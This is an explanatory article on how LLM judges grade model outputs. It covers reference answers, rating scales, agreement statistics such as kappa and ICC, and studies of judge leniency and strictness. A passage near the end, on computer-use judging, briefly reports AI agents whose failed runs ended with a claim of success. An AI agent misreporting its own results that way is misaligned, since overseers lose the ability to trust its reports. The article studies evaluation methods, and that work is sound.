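# Reference Answers and Rating Scales in LLM-as-Judge Evaluation

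## How an LLM judge works and how its quality is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade a model's output. Developers use LLM judges to score benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to compare chatbot responses, summaries, computer code and other text that a simple program cannot grade. A program that checks multiple-choice answers cannot easily check whether an explanation of inflation is right, because a right explanation can take thousands of forms. People can grade such explanations, but they are slow and expensive.

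Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The method then came into wide use. But an agreement rate such as 80% is hard to interpret without knowing which verdicts the judge could return and whose judgments it was compared with.

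### The parts of a judge prompt

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) trained an open model to grade long answers from four inputs: the instruction, the answer to grade, a rubric and a reference answer. The invented prompt below has the same parts.

> You will grade one answer to a question, using only the criteria below.
>
> Question: Why does ice float on water?
>
> Candidate answer: Ice floats because it is colder than water, and cold things weigh less.
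>
> Reference answer (worth 5 points): Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. Ice is therefore less dense than liquid water, and a less dense solid floats.
>
> Criteria: Does the answer give the correct physical cause?
>
> 1: The answer gives no cause.
>
> 2: The answer gives a wrong cause.
>
> 3: The answer mentions density or expansion but makes a serious error about it.
>
> 4: The answer gives the right cause but skips a step or adds a small error.
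>
> 5: The answer gives the right cause without error.
>
> Output format: Write one or two sentences of feedback. Then write "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 5.

The candidate answer is the text being judged, and in this example it deserves a 2. The rubric contains the criteria and a description of what an answer must be like to earn each of the five scores. The judge compares the candidate answer with the reference answer. According to Kim and colleagues, this lets the judge look at what the two answers share instead of solving the problem itself. The feedback comes before the score because a language model writes text in sequence, so the score can draw on the reasons already written. A short program then extracts the score from the reply.

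Many prompts contain much less. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists four qualities (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness) and asks for a single whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. It has no reference answer or level descriptions, so it doesn't define how a 71 differs from a 74.

The writer of a judge prompt therefore makes two choices that can change the grades for the same question and candidate answer. The first is whether to include a reference answer. Without that paragraph, the ice prompt would change from reference-guided to reference-free judging, in which the judge has only its own knowledge of physics. The second is what the judge may return. If the words "correct" and "incorrect" replaced the five levels, the judge would give a binary verdict. With a graded scale, the writer must also choose the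 granularity, which is the number of distinct levels and is separate from the numeric range. A scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 25 has a wide range but only five levels.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

The ice prompt is pointwise, meaning the judge grades one answer by itself. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers to the same question, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise comparison scales badly, while pointwise grades can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. With twenty models, comparing every pair takes 190 judgments per question, while pointwise grading takes twenty.

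*PersEvalBench* (2026) measured how often judges miss differences between answers. Five judges graded 403 pairs of answers, in which one answer used a person's history appropriately and the other did not. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 (pointwise judging), they gave the better answer the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score to both in 35.9%, and the worse answer the higher score in about 1%. Breaking the ties by coin toss would raise pointwise accuracy to about 81%. When the judges compared the two answers directly, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time.

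A forced comparison produces a winner even when there is no difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave two sets of answers pointwise scores that differed on average by 0.19 on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini by 0.36. Neither gap was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners in pairwise mode, and on many questions with almost equal scores the winner changed when the comparison was repeated. Pairwise preferences are also more easily swayed than absolute scores by features that judges favor but that don't improve an answer. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added such features to the answers, which reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores.

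A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. Their cautious remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Even a consistent verdict doesn't show that the winning answer is good, since one wrong explanation of why ice floats can be better than another.

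### Measuring agreement with people

Open-ended questions usually have no answer key, and the judge stands in for a person who would otherwise grade the answers. So researchers collect human ratings on a sample of answers and check how closely the judge reproduces them. When a question has a definite solution, they can instead compare the judge's verdict with whether the answer is correct. Researchers use several measures of closeness, which can give quite different results for the same judge.

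Percent agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the same grade. It is misleading when one grade is much more common than the others. If humans label 90 of 100 answers correct and a judge accepts all 100, percent agreement is 90%, but the judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 100%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with pₑ, the agreement to expect if the two raters kept their own habits but paid no attention to the items:

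κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To get pₑ, we multiply the two raters' frequencies for each grade and add up the products. The judge grades every answer "correct" and the humans grade 90% of them "correct", so the product for that grade is 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9. For "incorrect" it is 0 × 0.1 = 0. So pₑ is 0.90, the same as pₒ, and kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

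*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of the difference. It tested thirteen judges on answers to 400 trivia questions, using both percent agreement and Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled grades. Most of the judges looked alike on percent agreement. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored well above 80%, but its Scott's pi was 0.59. Some judges with high percent agreement also gave a model an overall score 10 to 20 points away from the human score.

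Kappa is also misleading when nearly every item has the same label. If two careful raters each reject 5 of 100 answers, and 2 of those rejections coincide, they agree on 94 answers. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is 0.37, which sounds poor. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK calculates chance agreement as if the labels were evenly split, while AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks when one label dominates. For the same 100 answers, PABAK is 0.88 and AC1 is 0.93.

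*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that chance-corrected agreement is the wrong measure for choosing a judge when the true labels are known. It prefers balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. The judge that accepts everything scores 50% on this measure, the same as flipping a coin. Balanced accuracy seems right for binary verdicts on questions with an answer key, but it does not help much where the "truth" is itself a set of opinions.

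Graded scores need an agreement measure that accounts for the distance between scores, because a 4 is nearer to a 5 than to a 1. Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, while weighted kappa penalizes larger mismatches more. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic weighted kappa for its ordered scores, so a two-point mismatch counts four times as much as a one-point mismatch. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, defined as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also handle more than two raters and missing ratings.

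Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight-line relationship with the human scores. Constant offsets between the two do not affect it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Its absolute-agreement form counts offsets between raters as error, so offsets lower the ICC. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance, in points, between the judge's score and the human score.

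If humans score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge rates each answer one point too high.

| Measure | Value for this judge |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, treating scores as equally spaced | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rater | 0.77 |
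| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point |

All seven figures are correct. This judge works perfectly for ranking answers. But if a score of 4 means "good enough to publish", anyone relying on the judge will publish answers that people would have sent back. If a paper reports only the correlation, readers can't tell which of these matters.

### Why the number of levels changes the figures

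Raw agreement also depends on how many grades the raters can choose from. Two raters who pick at random, with every level equally likely, agree 50% of the time on two levels, 20% on five, 10% on ten and 1% on a hundred. Agreement of 60% is therefore only slightly better than chance on two levels (kappa 0.20) but well above chance on five (kappa 0.50). Higher raw agreement doesn't show that a yes/no judge is better than a five-point judge.

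Real raters use some grades more often than others, so the true rate of chance agreement depends on the grades they actually give. If two people on a hundred-point scale only use the multiples of ten from 10 to 100, they are using ten levels. MAE also depends on the scale, since one point is a quarter of the range on a scale from 1 to 5 and a hundredth of it on a scale from 0 to 100. Dividing MAE by the range only partly corrects for this, because two random scorers differ on average by 50% of the range with two levels, 40% with five and about 34% with a hundred.

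Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed on about 63% of pairwise comparisons when ties counted as a verdict and 81% when they did not. *MindTailor* (2026) uses these figures for comparison. Its judges GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a similar gap, agreeing with each other on 66% of comparisons with ties and 82% without. Part of the increase occurs because two options produce more chance agreement than three. The rest comes from excluding close calls.

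Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how far raw agreement overstates a judge's quality in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 21 judges, from GPT-4o to the frontier models of April 2026, on three sets of pairwise comparisons: MT-Bench, which has expert preferences; JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. On MT-Bench, every judge's exact-match rate exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with an exact-match rate of 84.9%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

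Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between exact match and kappa to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench chance agreement cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and an exact-match rate of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. They report about 0.48. Ties are the most likely source of the difference. The exact-match rate excludes every comparison that humans called a tie, whereas the kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 implies agreement of roughly 65% over all comparisons, close to the 63% between humans. So the exact-match figures do overstate how well the judges agree with humans, largely because they exclude the comparisons in which people saw no winner.

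Norman and colleagues found that judges' rankings changed from one benchmark to the next. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. Matching people's preferences, which MT-Bench tests, is evidently a different skill from spotting correct answers, which JudgeBench tests. For all these numbers, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning where they could, and judges that reason first may do better.

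### When the human raters disagree

The discussion so far treats the human label as the right answer. Often that label is the average, median or majority vote of several people who rated the item differently. Carelessness explains only some of their disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) points to items on which more than one rating is reasonable. When a rater must pick one option for such an item, the label doesn't show which other options the rater would also accept, and a judge that picks one of those is wrongly counted as making an error.

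The usual standard for a judge's agreement with people is how well people agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), the average kappa between human raters was 0.801, and the judges that passed as human-like had values from 0.781 to 0.816. The same judge can come close to the human level on one criterion and fall far short on another. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among the people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two criteria that are more subjective.

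This comparison favors the judge if its scores are compared with the median of the human ratings while each human's scores are compared with those of other single humans. A median of six ratings is steadier than any one of them because individual quirks cancel out, so it is easier to agree with. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in an earlier study of commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change to their code. Six people had rated how well each of 400 messages explained the reason for the change. GPT-4 agreed with their median at an alpha of 0.75, while the six agreed among themselves at 0.69, so GPT-4 looked better than a human rater. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement was 0.78, higher than GPT-4's.

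Newer judges did not restore it. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached between 0.60 and 0.64 with the same prompt. The test put them at a slight disadvantage, since the earlier study had picked GPT-4 and this prompt as its best combination. Still, the three models did not consistently improve results on the other two tasks He and colleagues examined, code summaries and code readability.

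Results on disputed items alone, which *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan et al., 2024) recommends examining alongside the overall figure, can also mislead. Items are disputed because those particular raters disagreed on them, and this by itself lowers the human score. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to beat people by a wide margin, but when He et al. put a held-out human in the judge's place, that human appeared to beat people too.

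The choice of human raters can matter more than any of this. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Scores from one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, correlated with the experts' averages at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the rest of the crowd's at about 0.62, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so the two panels seem to have rated different things. It is unclear why, since both had the same instructions, though the experts saw each other's ratings before a second round.

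### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same grade when asked the same thing again. Validity is whether the grade measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too much is repeatable but not valid. Repeatability is easy to test because it takes no human ratings, so it is tempting to measure it instead of validity.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested the consistency and accuracy of two small, locally run judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times using a rubric that described five score bands. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. However, their scores correlated only weakly with the human averages, at 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, with mean absolute errors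 of 27.7 and 18.6 points. Llama was therefore more consistent but less accurate. Most of its error came from scoring too high, by an average of 23 points compared with 9.5 for Qwen.

Human disagreement cannot explain this, because the ICC for the nine raters' average was 0.996. The two judges also correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with people, which is a reason not to validate one judge with another. But the setting was extreme because all the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. If most of the answers were bad, there was little variation in quality for a correlation to detect. Both judges are also several generations old. The study shows that high repeatability and poor validity can occur together, but its correlations are weak evidence of how a current frontier judge would perform.

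Newer judges can also be highly repeatable but biased. The most repeatable judge in the experiments of Norman and colleagues was Qwen 3 8B, with a test–retest value of 0.992 on MT-Bench (an alpha across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect). It also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, and on JudgeBench it changed its verdict in 37% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a widely used commercial model, had a test–retest value of 0.988 and the second-strongest position bias. High repeatability does not make a judge useful, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, had test–retest values above 0.95 on both benchmarks and changed their verdicts after a swap in under 4% of cases.

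Some statistics that seem to measure a judge's reliability mostly describe the answers it graded. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists, using answers built so that the right verdict on every item was known. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistent a test's items are with one another. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the true verdicts, which contain no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A direct comparison with the true verdicts did describe the judge, showing that it accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

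## Reference answers for questions with one correct answer

One question in MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built for their study, asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Suppose a candidate answer uses the coordinate formula but contains a sign error and gives the area as 0. A reference-free judge has to calculate the correct area, 3, before comparing it with the candidate's answer, while a reference-guided judge has the 3 in its prompt and only has to make the comparison.

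A judge that cannot solve the problem has nothing to compare the candidate answer with. It can still check whether the steps look orderly, the formula is familiar and the tone is confident, but wrong answers from language models often have all of these qualities. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes two ways the solving step fails. The judge may lack the knowledge, for example because the question concerns a recent event or an obscure person, or it may have the knowledge and still produce a confident wrong verdict. In both cases, the verdict looks the same as a sound one.

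A judge can check answers to some problems without solving them. For example, it can substitute a proposed root into an equation, which is much easier than finding the root. It can't check the year of a treaty or the accounting treatment of a lease this way, so it has to rely on its own knowledge of the answer.

### The first reference-guided prompts

Zheng and colleagues introduced reference-guided grading because GPT-4 was accepting wrong answers to elementary maths problems. They had GPT-4 compare answers by two small open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten maths questions. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, giving twenty judgments, and a judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

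| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compare the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Step-by-step | Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | Compare both answers with a reference | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 wrote the references itself. Zheng and colleagues gave it each question in a separate request, without the candidates' answers, and pasted the result into the judge prompt. The references therefore contained only what GPT-4 could work out by itself. It could solve some of the problems when asked about them alone, but went wrong when the prompt also included the candidates' answers. Even when the step-by-step prompt instructed it to solve the problem first, it often repeated a candidate's mistake in its own working. A separate request prevents this because GPT-4 solves the problem before seeing any candidate's answer.

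With only ten questions, chance could easily explain the difference between six failures and three, but it is much less likely to explain the drop from fourteen.

Self-written references are still used in a weaker form. Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that compares chatbots on difficult user requests, prompts the judge to write its own answer before evaluating the two candidates (the prompt is reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). But the judge receives the candidates' answers with this instruction, so the design is closer to the step-by-step prompt than to the separate request.

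### When the judge does not know the answer

A reference answer that the judge writes itself can protect it from being misled, but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The figures below come from the April 2026 revision, and some differ from those in the first version of March 2025.

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with full worked answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and verify. Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their reference answers by hand. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three annotators graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not sure, and a mistake in any part made the whole answer incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues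 excluded the 14% or so of answers that got no clear verdict, which left 1,036 for pointwise judging. From these they also formed 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

Five of the six models then served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi 4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, could not keep to the output format. Each judge was tested with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human-written one. Every judge could reason before giving its verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five runs, so any benefit from a reference is in addition to those two common improvements.

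In pointwise judging, GPT-4o's kappa with the human annotators was 0.47 with no reference, 0.52 with its own reference and 0.68 with the human reference. The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge got right from those it got wrong.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
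| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

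When a judge had answered a question wrong itself, its verdicts without a reference were only slightly better than chance. Writing its own reference helped little or not at all, since that reference was usually wrong too. With the human reference, every judge reached at least 0.56. GPT-4o's figures in the "wrong" row are uncertain by about 0.14 either way, because it failed relatively few questions. When Krumdick and colleagues repeated the test with a differently worded prompt, they got 0.10, 0.10 and 0.67, the same pattern with a somewhat smaller gain.

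Without a reference, GPT-4o's overall kappa (0.47) is higher than its kappa on either the questions it can solve or those it cannot (0.46 and 0.16). Pooling the two groups can produce this result. If answers to the questions it can solve are mostly correct and answers to the others are mostly wrong, a judge that simply accepts more answers in the first group will show some agreement across the pooled questions. The overall kappa can therefore be moderate even when the judge is nearly useless on the hard questions.

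The pairwise results show the same weakness. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had not. With no reference, its kappa on the questions it had failed was 0.30, so its own wrong answer seems to have been worse than no reference. With the human reference, it was 0.83. Pairwise kappas were generally higher than pointwise ones, but this doesn't show that pairwise judging is better, because every pair contained exactly one correct answer.

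A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. But as a pointwise judge, Qwen with human references had a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o without references had 0.47. The advantage was much smaller in pairwise judging, where Qwen with references had an F1 of 0.85 and GPT-4o without them had 0.82. F1 combines the share of a judge's selections that are correct with the share of correct options it selects.

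These experiments favor the human reference in one respect, because the annotators saw the same references and had instructions to grade as if they were correct. A judge given the human reference was therefore applying the same standard as the annotators, and if the reference contained an error, both would tend to make the same mistake and count as agreeing. The analysts had checked the references repeatedly, so shared errors probably explain only a small part of the gain.

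Krumdick and colleagues also tried simpler programs on the pairwise task, each of which picked the answer that was more similar to the human reference. All of them did worse than even the weakest LLM judge with a human reference. ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, had a kappa of 0.26, and the best of three such word-overlap measures reached 0.28. The best embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, reached 0.35. Similarity to a correct answer is a poor guide to correctness because one wrong digit in a long financial calculation can make the answer incorrect and leave almost every word the same. Reward models, which companies train to predict human preferences and which were given no reference, did not do much better, with a kappa of 0.44 for the best of five.

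### Correctness matters more than authorship

Human references might help because they are correct, or because people write clearer explanations than models do. To find out which, Krumdick and colleagues compared five kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The kappas combine the results of all five judges.

| Reference in the prompt | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written and correct | 0.69 |
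| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The wrong references kept the style of the human originals but changed the final answer, and they were by far the worst of the five. The checked GPT-4o references did almost as well as the human ones, and the gap may be noise, since each figure is uncertain by 0.06 or 0.07. Random references did about as well as none, so the gain does not come from giving the judge more text or an example of good work.

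We should expect this if the judge mainly compares the candidate answer with the reference. Such a judge would count every difference as the candidate's error, regardless of who wrote the reference. A wrong reference would then make correct answers look wrong, and judges given wrong references did reject many correct answers, though they accepted few incorrect ones. An irrelevant reference does less damage because the judge can recognize that it belongs to a different question.

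A judge that always followed the wrong references would have rejected almost every answer, giving a kappa near zero. The judges did slightly better, partly because they compared answers with the references carelessly and partly because GPT-4o sometimes detected an error in the reference and disregarded it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that scores become unreliable when judges disregard references that conflict with the answers they would otherwise give.

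Wrong references also occur in published benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote the references that MT-Bench supplies for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. In the reference for the triangle question, one of the 15, GPT-4 wrote 3 instead of −3, got an area of 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge given that reference would tend to reject the correct answer and accept the one with the sign error.

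A model can draft the reference answers, as long as someone competent checks them and repairs or discards the bad ones. This takes less work than writing them from scratch, though an expert still has to check the answers to difficult questions.

The source of the reference also affects self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. In the pointwise experiments, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those written by others, and the gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or one it had written. This is probably because a model that misunderstands a question makes the same mistake when answering it, writing the reference and judging, so its wrong answer matches its wrong reference. Human references reduced the gap and lowered both kinds of error. This is an argument against letting one competitor write unchecked references for a benchmark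 that ranks models from several companies.

### Reference-free judges accept too much

A judge without a reference answer tends to accept wrong answers more often than it rejects correct ones. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) studied this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first ran calibration experiments to measure how much each judge knew about the task it was going to grade. They then ran sensitivity experiments, adding or omitting the reference answer and changing its position in the prompt.

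Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding reference information changed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings, though a typical effect would be smaller. Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the changes with human annotations and found that they generally moved toward the human verdict, although a judge could also change a verdict for the worse by following the reference too literally. They recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a reference-free judge, to see how much its verdicts change.

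*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) shows how lenient such judges can be. Four judges, including Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, graded short answers to factual questions from PopQA, and their verdicts served as rewards for training another model. Each judge accepted an answer when its estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct passed a threshold. At the default threshold, the judges accepted between 62% and 87% of all answers, including 18% to 55% of the wrong ones.

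Raising the threshold is a poor substitute for a reference, because it makes the judge reject more answers without helping it identify the wrong ones. To bring acceptance down to 35% of answers, the thresholds for the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma judges had to rise to between 0.97 and 0.998. At that level, a judge usually rejects answers that it considers probably correct. The judges rejected answers more often on questions they could not answer, but two thirds to four fifths of the rejections were still on questions they answered correctly. These figures are also a problem for the simplest version of the solve-then-compare account, since they show that a judge that knows the answer to a question can still misgrade someone else's answer.

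Other studies also find that most of the judges' errors are wrong acceptances. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, wrong acceptances made up 60–65% of the errors by the three best judges. In *OSReward* (2026), where judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of what it had done, so they missed failed runs that ended with a claim of success. A confident wrong answer may mislead a judge in a similar way, although computer use is very different from question answering. The share of errors that are wrong acceptances also depends on the material, because a judge that grades mostly wrong answers has more opportunities to accept one.

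### Errors that remain with a reference

Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the question, but it still requires rules for what counts as a match, and a judge that isn't given any has to make up its own. The human annotators in the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues needed written rules even though they had reference answers. If the reference was "December 20", they had to mark "December" incorrect because it was underspecified, and "December 20, in Paris" correct as long as the extra detail was not false.

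Judges given a reference answer often grade more strictly than people do. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, gave reference answers to three judges (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5) and compared them with three graduate students who had the same references. Three candidate models each answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, which made nine combinations of model and dataset. The judges' majority vote gave the candidate a lower score than the students' majority vote in eight combinations and the same score in the ninth. Most of the differences were a point or two. The largest was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the students marked 55% of the Llama candidate's answers correct and the judges marked 48% correct. Agreement between judges and students was consistently higher on TriviaQA, whose answers are usually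 a name or a short phrase. The Llama judge's kappa with the students reached 0.93 there for one candidate.

The tendency to grade too strictly was stronger in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used questions about legislation with official answers. The LLM judge disagreed with human raters on 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers, and in nearly all of these cases it rejected an answer that the raters accepted. It rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the incorrect ones. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer, whereas the human raters would accept them.

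Under Thakur and colleagues' rules, the judge would have been right to reject some of those answers that the human raters accepted. The benchmark's designer has to decide whether "December" is an acceptable answer. If the prompt doesn't include that decision, the measured error rate partly reflects a difference in rules between the judge and the raters.

Differences in wording also cause judging errors, particularly outside English. In *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) tested judges on short factual questions in Telugu, a major language of southern India. Open-weight judges systematically marked down correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. Gemini came closest to the human ratings, but its strictness varied.

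References do not always make judges strict. Thakur and colleagues gave references to all their judges, several of them small models, and found that the judges tended to be lenient. Measuring how often a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones on a sample is therefore safer than assuming it will be too strict or too lenient.

### Whether stronger judges still need references

Krumdick and colleagues tested only judges from 2024 or earlier. The best of them, GPT-4o, got about a third of the finance questions wrong, and current models would presumably miss far fewer. If references mainly help with questions that a judge cannot answer, it seems to follow that better models will eventually not need them.

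This argument is sound for a fixed set of questions. A late-2026 frontier model that grades small models on grade-school arithmetic gains little from an answer key. But developers don't keep using the same questions. Once most models answer a question correctly, it no longer distinguishes between them, so developers building a new benchmark look for questions that current models fail. A judge that is also a current model will fail most of those questions too.

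Suppose, for illustration, that a judge without references misgrades 5% of answers to questions it can solve and 40% of answers to questions it cannot. On an old benchmark where it can solve 95% of the questions, it misgrades about 7% of answers. On a new benchmark where it can solve only 30% of the questions, it misgrades about 30% of answers. A better judge will make fewer errors on the new benchmark, but its error rate will rise again when a harder benchmark replaces that one.

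Experiments from 2026 support parts of this reasoning. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on questions with a single answer was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 without any help, though part of that gain is mechanical because a correct answer repeats the reference. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) gave the verified answer to recent judges in 60 designs and had them grade 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Accuracy was about 96–97%, with little difference between designs. The choice of model and prompt seems to matter much less once the judge has the right answer.

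The 96–97% accuracy partly reflects how the study chose the correct labels. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the study used their majority verdict as the correct label. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers and at least 90% agreed on another 124, so people decided only the remaining 47. This rule guarantees an average accuracy of at least 90%, even if the judges share a mistake. The finding that designs differ little is more reliable than the accuracy figure, but it also rests mostly on answers that were easy for nearly all the designs.

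We can't say how much a reference helps the best current judges until someone repeats Krumdick and colleagues' comparison using frontier judges from late 2026, on questions those judges get wrong. The revised paper kept the original models because each additional model needs another round of expert grading. A newer model may, for example, be better than GPT-4o at recognizing when it doesn't know an answer, and so make fewer confident mistakes. But there is still reason to expect a benefit from a reference, because without one, a judge that believes a wrong answer has nothing in its prompt to correct it.

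Sometimes no reference answer is available, as when an AI agent answers new questions from users. Badshah and colleagues replace the reference with web search when the judge is unsure. The judge first grades the answer from memory and receives an uncertainty score. If the score is below a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the results to the prompt and has the judge grade again. If the new uncertainty score is above a second threshold, the judge gives no verdict.

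The method sets the thresholds so that the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. It runs the judge on a sample of answers whose correctness is known, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate from the errors it observes. For example, if the judge makes 45 errors in 300 verdicts, the observed rate is 15%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 19%. The thresholds would then meet a limit of 20% but not one of 18%.

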